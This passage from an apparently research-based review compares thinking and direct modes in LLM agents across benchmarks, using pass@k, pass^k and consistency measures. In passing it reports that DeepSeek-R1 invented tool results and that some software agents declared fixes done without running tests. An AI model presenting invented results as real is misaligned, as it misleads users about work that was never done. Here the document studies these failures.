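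On the airline tasks, extended thinking beat direct mode on all three measures: success on one attempt, five successes in a row, and at least one success in five. This suggests that reasoning doesn't always make an agent less reliable in exchange for more varied attempts. On the retail tasks, extended thinking was slightly worse on all three measures. The ranking of the two modes did not change between one attempt and five on either set of tasks.

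The plain think tool's results are closer to those of the phone agents. On the airline tasks, it raised the share solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) by 14 points, but the share solved in all five (pass^5) stayed at 10%, or 5 of the 50 tasks. Unlike the phone agents, the airline agent also improved on a single attempt. Anthropic's claim that the improvements from the tool lasted up to five attempts holds for the retail tasks and for the version with a prompt, but not for the plain tool on the airline tasks.

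Adding a prompt produced by far the largest gain, raising pass^5 from 10% to 34%. The prompt told the agent to list the relevant rules, check for missing information and verify that its plan complied with the policy, and it included worked examples about cancellations and baggage fees. It may therefore have helped by drawing attention to particular rules as well as by improving the reasoning. The experiment can't separate these two effects because no configuration had the prompt without the tool.

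Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. In retail, for example, extended thinking succeeded all five times on 63 of 115 tasks and direct mode on 67. Anthropic's text and table give somewhat different airline results, but both show a large gain from the prompted tool over direct mode. The text reports success rates on one attempt of 57.0% for the prompted tool and 37.0% for direct mode.

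Anthropic expected the tool to help most in tasks with long chains of tool calls, detailed policies or mistakes that have serious consequences. It found no improvement when the agent needed only a single tool call or had few rules to follow. Many phone steps are more like these simpler cases, since the agent often only has to find the right button. In a later note, the company recommends extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved since the test.

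### Where reasoning helps and where it replaces acting

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, found a similar divide between planning and using tools. They tested three ordinary models and five reasoning models on nine kinds of task. The table compares two ordinary models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two reasoning models on writing a plan, choosing a tool and filling in its settings, and shopping on a simulated website.

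| Model | Writing a plan | Using a tool | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 89.2% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 82.9% | 70.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 90.9% | 86.5% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.6% | 16.2% | 78.2% |

Reasoning seems to help a lot with planning, though two weaker reasoning models planned badly, and to make little difference on the shop tasks. DeepSeek-R1 did badly with tools because it tended to invent data when no real-time result was available. The reasoning version of Claude didn't have this problem, so reasoning alone isn't enough to cause it. These comparisons are between different models, so they can't show how much of any gap comes from reasoning.

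Zhou and colleagues also let the agents reflect on feedback and try again. The stronger reasoning models usually came close to their best result after one or two rounds, while models without built-in reasoning often needed four or five. GPT-4o's shopping score rose from 81.8% to 98.2%, the same as DeepSeek-R1's. With feedback, the models without built-in reasoning gained more from extra attempts. The result was the opposite in the phone experiment, but there the agent learned nothing from one attempt to the next.

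An agent that invents a tool's result is predicting what an action would do instead of taking it. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour in agents that fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and described three forms of it. Some agents keep planning and hardly act. Others issue several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked. Others stop without running a test because they predict that a fix will work or that the task is hopeless.

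Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the agents' records from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the fix had succeeded. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems, but that doesn't establish that overthinking caused the failures. A weak model may both struggle with the software and fall back on its own predictions. Consistent with this, Cuadron and colleagues found higher scores in smaller models.

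More reasoning didn't necessarily mean more overthinking in this sense. On one attempt, OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the problems with high reasoning effort and 21.0% with low effort. Its average overthinking score was 2.43 with high effort and 2.77 with low effort. The paper's text puts the low-effort score 35% higher, but these averages differ by only 14%. Either way, o1 relied more on feedback from the software when it reasoned more.

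However, high effort cost $1,400 for the whole test, compared with $400 for low effort. Cuadron and colleagues therefore ran the low-effort agent several times and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score. With two attempts it solved 27.3% of the problems for $800, and with three it solved 30.3% for $1,200, not counting the cost of the judge. So three low-effort attempts did about as well as one high-effort attempt, even though the judge didn't know which attempts had succeeded.

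How the agent issued commands mattered more than how much it reasoned. When o1 at high effort called tools through its built-in format instead of writing commands as ordinary text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. On a separate test of tool use over several turns, the same change raised its score only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains the larger gain.

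## Evidence from mathematics, coding and question answering

On mathematics and programming problems, the pattern can be the opposite of the one seen in phone agents. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, found that thinking mode matched or beat direct mode on one attempt, but direct mode caught up as attempts increased.

Ma and colleagues' main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model from early 2025 that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces from its much larger model R1. They used the NoThinking method, with its ready-made trace, for direct mode. The seven benchmarks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench), programming (LiveCodeBench) and formal proofs that a computer can check (MiniF2F and ProofNet).

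With no special limit on length, the two modes did about equally well on the proofs at every number of attempts. On the other five benchmarks, direct mode did worse with one attempt but matched the other mode by the largest number tested (16 or 64). Direct mode used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens across the benchmarks.

The model could still reason in direct mode, however. One problem was to find xy, given that x and y are both greater than 1 and log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10. The model wrote 373 tokens in direct mode, including its working, and 6,099 in thinking mode. In the thinking trace, it reached the right answer, 25, fairly early. It then tried x = y = 5, found that this failed, and went through a long series of numerical approximations before settling on 25 again.

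The experiment therefore compares short working with long working. Unlike a phone agent's bare action, even short working can vary between attempts, much as a reasoning trace can.

Short working isn't always a good substitute for long reasoning on a single attempt. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the AIME 2024 problems in thinking mode, with an average of 11,394 tokens. In direct mode it solved 24%, and still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens.

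### Equal attempts and equal computing

Ma and colleagues also compared the modes at similar token budgets, whereas Qu and colleagues matched only the number of attempts. With about 700 tokens per attempt on AMC 2023, direct mode scored 51.3% and thinking mode 28.9%. Below roughly 3,000 tokens, direct mode generally scored higher at every number of attempts. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking mode scored higher with one attempt, but direct mode scored higher with two or more.

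The budget matching puts thinking mode at a disadvantage, though. Its token cap was slightly below the average number of tokens direct mode used. When a trace reached the cap, the software closed it and made the model give a final answer. A model trained to write thousands of tokens on such problems had to stop after 700. The 28.9% therefore measures how well it answers when interrupted, and is weak evidence of how well thinking mode works in normal use.

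A fairer test lets every trace finish and gives direct mode more attempts for the same money. If an attempt in thinking mode costs r times as much as one in direct mode, the comparison is between

pass@k in thinking mode and pass@(rk) in direct mode.

In the earlier worked example of easy and hard steps, thinking mode reached 95.0% success after eight attempts, compared with 80.1% for direct mode. If the budget for one thinking-mode attempt covers four direct-mode attempts, direct mode can make 32 attempts and reaches 94.2%. If it covers five, direct mode can make 40 attempts and reaches 96.1%, which is higher than thinking mode's rate.

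For a single step, one can also work out how many direct attempts a thinking attempt is worth. If the success chances are p_T with thinking and p_D without, the number is

ln(1 − p_T) / ln(1 − p_D)

On the hard steps of the example, where p_T is 0.20 and p_D is 0.05, reasoning is worthwhile only if an attempt with it uses less than about 4.3 times as much compute as a direct attempt.

The formal proofs come closest to this kind of test, because the proof checker Lean can identify a correct attempt. Direct attempts proved slightly more statements than single attempts with full-length thinking (36.4% against 34.8% on MiniF2F, and 6.9% against 5.5% on ProofNet), and used about a quarter of the tokens in total on each benchmark.

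Tokens are only one of the resources an attempt uses. Where attempts are hard to reset or undo, as on a phone, comparing equal numbers of attempts is more relevant than comparing equal numbers of tokens. But a server can run many short attempts in parallel and finish them sooner than one long trace.

### Diversity does not explain the catching up

Direct mode's gain from extra attempts might suggest that its answers were more varied. Ma and colleagues checked this by measuring the entropy of the answers to each question and averaging over questions:

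| Benchmark and token budget | Thinking mode | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 1,800 | 3.66 | 3.76 |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 3.03 | 3.43 |
| AMC 2023, 700 | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| AMC 2023, 1,700 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| OlympiadBench, 800 | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| OlympiadBench, 1,900 | 1.16 | 1.42 |

Neither mode consistently gave more varied answers. On AMC 2023 at 700 tokens, thinking mode had higher entropy and a much lower score, presumably because many of its interrupted traces ended in guesses. Ma and colleagues suggest that direct mode benefits because its entropy varies less from question to question. Its entropy did vary less on AIME and AMC, but the two modes were almost the same in this respect on OlympiadBench.

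In thinking mode, the larger budget lowered entropy on all three benchmarks, and by more than in direct mode. Giving a trace enough room to finish seems to make different attempts agree more. The phone agents showed the opposite pattern, as their decisions usually varied more when they reasoned.

### Stretching the reasoning past its end

Too much reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, they replaced the closing marker with the word "Wait" to make it continue. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. Extending its reasoning to 1,100 tokens raised accuracy to 87.3%, but at 15,980 tokens accuracy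 fell to 70.3%. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and benchmarks.

Answer entropy grew as the reasoning traces got longer. On GSM-8K, it rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, a harder benchmark, it first rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then rose to 3.0 as accuracy fell below its starting level.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a model in which answers are points on a line. The language model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The reward is a normal curve of variance s² around a target m. The average reward is the integral of the product of these two curves. To find it, imagine adding an independent error of variance s² to each answer. The sums are normal with mean μ and variance S = σ² + s², and the integral is their density at m. Writing d for the distance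 between m and μ,

average reward = exp(−d²/(2S)) / √(2πS)

A wider spread raises the exponential because more answers reach the target. Ghosal and colleagues call this effect coverage, which here does not mean the share of tasks solved. A wider spread also increases the square root in the denominator because more answers land far from the target, an effect they call dilution. The derivative of the logarithm of the average reward with respect to S is (d² − S)/(2S²), which is positive only while S is below d². If the answers centre far enough from the target that d is larger than s, the average reward rises until σ² = d² − s² and then falls. If d is smaller than s, any extra spread lowers it.

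With s = 1 and d = 3, for example, the reward rises from 0.004 at σ² = 0 to 0.081 at σ² = 8, then drops to 0.038 at σ² = 100. With d = 0, the reward falls as soon as σ² rises above 0.

A mixture of near and far targets can produce the phone agents' reversal. Suppose an answer is correct if it lies within 1 unit of the target, and that d, the distance between the model's average answer and the target, is 0 on half the questions and 3 on the rest. A model whose answers have a standard deviation of 1 succeeds 35% of the time on one attempt and 58% of the time at least once in eight attempts. With a standard deviation of 3, it succeeds 21% and 83% of the time. As with easy and hard steps, the reversal comes from averaging over questions.

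The model fits mathematics less well than it fits a dartboard. If the answer is 25, then 24 earns nothing, and there is no reason to expect that making answers more random would produce 25. Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain in accuracy an illusion because, in their view, it came from randomness rather than better reasoning. But accuracy rose on single attempts, so the right answers became more likely on average. Their data don't show whether the extra entropy caused this or merely accompanied it.

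They also measured only part of the diversity, because they sampled several answers after each fixed trace. This gives H(A|Z), the entropy of the answer given the trace, and leaves out differences between traces. On MATH-500, this entropy was almost zero after an ordinary trace, much as the phone agents' decisions were concentrated after a fixed trace. After many forced continuations, the same trace could lead to different answers.

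A forced "Wait" also differs from ordinary reasoning because the model had already finished. The software made it keep working on a grade-school problem until the trace was about 40 times its usual length. The experiment shows that more tokens can do harm and that voting over separate traces used them better, but not that models reason too long when left to stop by themselves.

Lengthening a trace can lower accuracy even when the added text contains no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces on factual questions with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Repeating the sentence worked better than writing it once, so the benefit didn't come only from being in thinking mode. But on the first set, the benefit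 grew only up to about 2,048 tokens of filler, then shrank steadily. Some of the harm from a stretched trace may therefore come from its length rather than its content.

### Tasks where reasoning leads throughout

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 answers per question. The models did better on one attempt with reasoning in every case, and the gap often widened with more attempts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k (the chance that at least one of k answers is correct) at some values of k. Unlike in mathematics, the models still did worse without reasoning after 100 attempts.

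Most of these questions ask for a single fact and require no derivation. Reasoning seems to help because the model recalls related facts before answering. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning off. This short list recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning. However, traces that contained a false fact were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

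A wider range of answers could also raise pass@k even if recall did not improve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measured how consistently models got the same question right. It collected eight answers per question from 13 models, with and without thinking. The questions covered 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The paper counts a fact as known only if the model answers each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. For the Oasis fact, two questions ask for the club given the band, and two ask for the band given the club.

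By this standard, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts in direct mode, but only 11% to 12% in thinking mode. Calderon and colleagues also found that models built for thinking answered the same question correctly more often when they reasoned. Reasoning therefore made factual recall more consistent, as well as raising the chance of at least one success in eight attempts. More varied answers alone could have raised that chance, but would not have made the models more consistently right.

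Thinking helped most where direct mode was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. Popular facts showed no sign of the overall loss that the phone agents had on easy cases.

Chain-of-thought reasoning can also help when questions include images. In *When to Think and When to Look*, Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on MMMU, a collection of exam-style questions with images in 30 subjects. They drew ten answers per question from InternVL3.5 at two sizes and Qwen3-VL at three. The thinking versions scored higher than the non-thinking versions at every number of attempts, and their scores generally varied less between runs. Scores rose steeply up to about six attempts and more slowly after that.

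The thinking versions could use up to 32,768 tokens and the others up to 16,384, but the main conclusions held when Bi and colleagues limited both to 16,384. The lead across ten attempts is weaker evidence than the lead on a single attempt, because most MMMU questions are multiple choice and ten random guesses will usually include the right option.

Qu and colleagues had tested two of the same Qwen3-VL pairs, at 4 and 8 billion parameters, on phone tasks, where the thinking versions scored almost five points lower on average. Both studies used these pairs, so differences in training between the two members of a pair can't explain why the thinking versions did worse in one study and better in the other. The kind of task probably matters a good deal, although the prompts, settings and scoring also differed.

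The results by subject support the same conclusion. Thinking often helped in mathematics, physics and engineering, but in literature, history, art and music, the 8B and 32B models often did at least as well over ten attempts without it. The 32B model with thinking got one question wrong in all ten attempts, while the version without thinking answered it correctly with a single token.

Reasoning helps with facts from Wikipedia but not with art or history. One difference is that MMMU usually supplies the possible answers. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to answer questions in the reverse direction from memory, but not when the right answer was among several options. Reasoning has less to retrieve when the answer is already shown, and a phone screen likewise shows most of the buttons an agent could press.

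### Writing reasoning out and being trained to reason

Training a model to reason can change its success rate even if it already wrote out its working before the training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and visual mathematics.

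Training increased the number of problems the model solved almost every time, but also the number it never solved. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over so many attempts, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems it solved. Of the GSM-8K problems the base model solved, it got 25 right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of those at least one solution had correct reasoning. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead, so lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage.

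Supervised fine-tuning, or ordinary training on examples, can have the same effect. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that pass@k fell rapidly as fine-tuning improved pass@1, and that later reinforcement learning didn't restore it. The paper calls this diversity collapse. The model increasingly concentrates its probability on a single line of reasoning and a single answer, so retrying helps little.

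The first few words of a model's reasoning may have a disproportionate effect on coverage. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that openings such as "Let" or "Okay" can commit a model either to working straight through a problem or to checking and backtracking. Forcing more varied openings recovered some of the lost coverage.

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mainly makes a model find its existing solutions more often. Later studies dispute how general that is. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B kept a wide lead over the original models, but it allowed only 16 attempts, and many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed only after more attempts than that. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems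 that the model had been unable to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable as training went on, so the total hid the gain.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that training could raise or lower coverage. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised a Qwen3 model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. On programming problems, training on mathematics alone moved coverage in the opposite direction from training on both mathematics and code. Yang's stricter statistical test showed that the crossings are also uncertain.

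These results make it hard to interpret comparisons between separately trained models. Yue and colleagues changed the training while having both models write out their reasoning, and Ma and colleagues removed the reasoning trace without changing the trained model. Comparing an ordinary model in direct mode with a reasoning model in thinking mode changes both the training and the trace.

Suppose that writing out reasoning adds 4 points to pass@1 and 6 to pass@64, while extra training adds 10 points to pass@1 but lowers pass@64 by 9. If the effects add up, a model with both scores 14 points higher on pass@1 and 3 points lower on pass@64 than a model with neither. Comparing only these two models would make it look as if written reasoning had lowered pass@64, although the extra training caused the drop.

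Training can also produce the pattern seen in the phone agents. On BoxNet, a Gemma-3 model trained on mathematics had a lower pass@1 than its base model but a higher pass@1024. This compared two stages of training rather than thinking and direct mode. The result is another reason to give the single-model phone agents more weight than the Qwen3-VL pairs.

Training can also improve performance in direct mode. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the DeepSeek model clearly outperformed Qwen-32B-Instruct on AIME and LiveCodeBench even with its trace removed. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's traces, as DeepSeek did here, raised the whole pass@k curve. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from the trained weights rather than the trace.

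### Which tasks and models go with each pattern

Reasoning can do the most harm when direct mode is already nearly always right. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on character-level tasks, many of which they could do almost perfectly. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored higher with thinking off. On four nearly solved tasks, Gemma4-31B did equally well in both modes. *SyntaxBench* attributes the losses to reasoning making answer formats less uniform. This is a particular risk when the evaluator accepts only one format, as in the phone tests.

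On tasks that depend on recognition, a model does better on one attempt when it answers directly than when it reasons first. Over several attempts, thinking mode can overtake direct mode only if the set also contains harder cases that reasoning helps with. In the MMMU subjects that depend on recognition, direct mode often stayed level or ahead.

Reasoning is more likely to help on the first attempt when the answer takes several steps to derive. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed over 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. Reasoning also helped on the factual questions, where the model has stored the answer but can't easily produce it. Whether direct mode catches up over repeated attempts depends on how often a single direct attempt succeeds. It caught up in competition mathematics, where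 even its short answers contained working, but not on factual questions, where it often lacked the associations that a reasoning trace would have supplied.

Weaker models gained more from reasoning on both factual and visual questions. In the phone tests, however, the larger GUI-Owl model lost as much from reasoning as the smaller one. Reinforcement learning usually improves the first attempt, but its effect on coverage varies with the training problems, the base model and the benchmark.

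## Repeated-run results for current agents

Agents running on the strongest models of 2026 still succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. Models with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how often this happens. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, covers retail orders, hotel bookings, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records and changes them. A run succeeds only if the final database matches the expected one, so a refund on the wrong order or an extra support ticket counts as a failure.

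### Same average, different reliability

The table shows the seven models with the highest pass@1.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 67 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 58 | 102 |
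| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 54 | 38 |

The success rates of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, differ by less than a percentage point on one attempt. Over 20 attempts, the share of tasks solved at least once was almost 23 points higher for Kimi, but Astra solved more than three times as many tasks on every attempt. Kimi succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 408 of the 507 tasks, compared with 129 for Astra. Kimi resembles a hypothetical model described by Dragoi and colleagues that has a 50% chance of solving each task, while Astra resembles their other hypothetical model, which either always or never solves a given task.

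Both models ran at medium reasoning effort, so spread can differ greatly even at the same reasoning setting. Differences in spread also change the rankings. Astra is fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. Opus 5 leads on both, but eight other models solved more tasks at least once.

Kimi solved all but 31 tasks at least once, so at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved are solvable. Each task accepts only one final database state, so an agent that misreads a company policy on every run will fail all 20 times.

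Li and colleagues calculated pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, instead of using the counting formula. A task solved 19 times out of 20 therefore counts as 36% of a success, although the agent failed once. The counting formula gives a pass^20 of 13.4% for Kimi and 45.6% for Astra. Opus 5's 47.53% matches 241 out of 507, so it seems to be a count already. The top two rank in the same order with either method.

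Some of the variation comes from the simulated user, a GPT-5.4-mini model that words its replies differently on each run. Its replies can also contain unsupported claims or contradictions. In an audit of 19,390 replies, two AI judges flagged 6.3% for these errors, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies.

Failures were also hard to spot. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs across 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed at least one record, ended the conversation normally and received no explicit error from its last tool call. A customer would often have no reason to ask for another attempt, so Kimi's high pass@20 may be of little use in practice.

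### The gap on other kinds of task

In *CausalDS*, a data analysis benchmark by Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), the agent gets a story about causes and effects and a table of data. It may have to estimate how strongly one variable affects another, or recognise that the data can't settle the question. The study ran GPT-6 Astra, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B ten times each on 45 tasks. On questions with a right or wrong answer, Astra's pass@k and pass^k curves were nearly flat and close together. For GLM and Qwen, the two curves were far apart by five attempts, as pass@k approached Astra's while pass^k kept falling.

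The agents ranked in the same order over three runs of a larger, harder exam with 97 right-or-wrong questions. Astra answered 94.8% correctly at least once and 86.6% all three times. GLM's figures were 89.7% and 68.0%, and Qwen's were 77.3% and 47.4%. Astra used about 16,000 tokens per task, compared with about a million for GLM. These totals include text resent to the model at every call, so they mostly reflect how many calls an agent made. Still, they suggest that an agent doesn't need long deliberation to be consistent.

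Astra was less consistent when it had to give a range for an estimate. Its worst range became sharply worse as Leban and colleagues considered more attempts. A model can therefore be less consistent on one kind of output than on another, even with much the same data.

An agent can also become more consistent by checking its work. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for simulating how structures bend and break, with five trials per task. When Claude Opus 5 wrote its program in one go, its pass@3 was 90.6% and its pass^3 65.9%. When it could run and revise the program before submitting it, the figures rose to 96.5% and 77.1%. Feedback from running the code improved both measures, whereas the phone agents gained coverage but lost reliability.

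Across six models and 17 tasks, the simpler of two agent programs raised the number of successes in 41 of 102 model-task pairs and lowered it in 12. With the other program, Kimi K3 used up its token budget in all five trials of a task it had solved five times out of five in a single pass, so more work before answering can make an agent fail a task it could already solve.

### What changes between runs

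Two runs can differ without either being wrong. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, distinguished the order of an agent's tool calls from the arguments it gives the tools, such as a date or a search query. The study ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input.

The tool-order score is calculated by dividing the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of calls into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracting the result from 1. The argument score is the number of settings two matching calls share, divided by the number of distinct settings in both. Average similarity was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. The argument score can make runs look less similar than they are. For example, two runs that create a calendar entry with the same date and time but different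 titles share two of four distinct settings, so they score 0.5.

Cases with a tool-order similarity of at least 0.90 had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest, while argument consistency didn't predict success. The scoring partly explains this. A run counted as correct only if the agent called every required tool, so skipping one both lowered similarity and made the run incorrect. Arguments only had to match certain patterns, which allowed harmless rewording. Rewording also affects the phone results, where Qu and colleagues counted a differently worded message about a science fair as a different decision.

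The models in this study are older, and several, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, have no thinking mode. Tool arguments can therefore vary a good deal even without a separate reasoning trace. The reasoning model o1 completed only seven of the tasks, and its scores were similar to those of the other models, at 0.89 for tool order and 0.58 for arguments.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and recommended monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge.

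### Measuring consistency apart from success

pass^k mixes how often an agent succeeds with how repeatable its results are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures meant to be independent of the success rate. One of them, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. It is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time at every task. Expanding the square gives

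outcome consistency = 1 − 4(pass^1 − pass^2)

Applied to Anthropic's τ-bench results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives an outcome consistency on the airline tasks of 0.50 in direct mode and 0.51 with extended thinking. On the retail tasks, it gives 0.65 in direct mode and 0.64 with extended thinking. Extended thinking raised the single-attempt success rate on airline tasks by eight percentage points, while outcome consistency barely changed.

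A lower outcome consistency score doesn't always mean the agent got worse, however. If reasoning raises an agent's chance of success at a hard task from 0.05 to 0.20, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 0.81 to 0.36. The measure also comes out too high when there are few runs. An agent with even odds on every task has a true score of 0 but would average 0.2 over five runs per task.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks. Success rates rose clearly, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score combines consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the agent's confidence predicts its success, so the slight improvement doesn't reflect consistency alone.

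In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examine only models' errors, which they split into bias, the part that stays the same across samples, and variance, the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share of total error due to variance. They drew at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer, and on software tasks where they took more actions.

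Harder questions tend to draw out longer reasoning, so this comparison confuses length with difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared samples within each question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher incoherence and about the same accuracy. On the software tasks, they scored each unit test as passed or failed, which makes the measure

error-incoherence = (pass^1 − pass^2) / (1 − pass^1)

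calculated over unit tests instead of whole tasks. When pass^1 is equal, higher incoherence means a lower pass^2 and a higher pass@2. That resembles the phone agents' trade-off, but without their loss on a single attempt.

Longer reasoning may be a symptom of uncertainty rather than a cause of inconsistent errors, since a model that happens to start with an uncertain line of reasoning will probably write more before it settles on an answer. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long samples.

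### Different amounts of reasoning in one model

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, running each 30 times on six tasks, including mathematics, programming and writing sonnets. Run noise is a standardised measure of how much a task's score varies between runs.

| Strategy | Average score | Run noise |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.134 | 3.91 |
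| Chain of thought | 0.279 | 2.71 |
| Majority vote over several chains | 0.227 | 8.11 |
| ReAct, alternating thoughts and actions | 0.304 | 4.11 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first search | 0.415 | 1.41 |
| Fleet of Agents, a search with many parallel agents | 0.455 | 1.20 |

When this model wrote out its reasoning, its score doubled and varied less between runs. Some of the gain probably came from formatting, because clearer prompts and better answer extraction later raised scores for every strategy, especially those that answer directly without written reasoning. Those fixes left the variation between runs essentially unchanged. This variation is measured on whole-benchmark scores, which can stay steady even if the model answers different questions correctly on each run.

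One run per system can easily give the wrong ranking. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, ReAct beat its nearest competitor, Fleet of Agents, in only 77% of paired runs.

Potatmitis and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of three newer models from minimal to high, with ten runs per setting. Output tokens rose steadily with effort, but the differences in quality were within the noise and the variance didn't fall.

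*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that diagnose failures in cloud software. When GPT-6 Luna was raised from medium to maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6.1 Sol from medium to extra high, accuracy on 90 cases rose by two to four percentage points, while each case took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Each setting was run only once, however. Three identical runs of Luna with the coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so a gain of a few points could easily be chance.

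Switching to the stronger model had a much larger effect on reliability. At medium effort, the share of cases that the agents solved in only one or two of three runs fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. The share they solved at least once rose by only two to seven points, so the share they solved every time must have risen by roughly 30 points. Bi and colleagues didn't repeat the runs at higher effort, so it's unknown whether more reasoning would have improved Luna's reliability as much.

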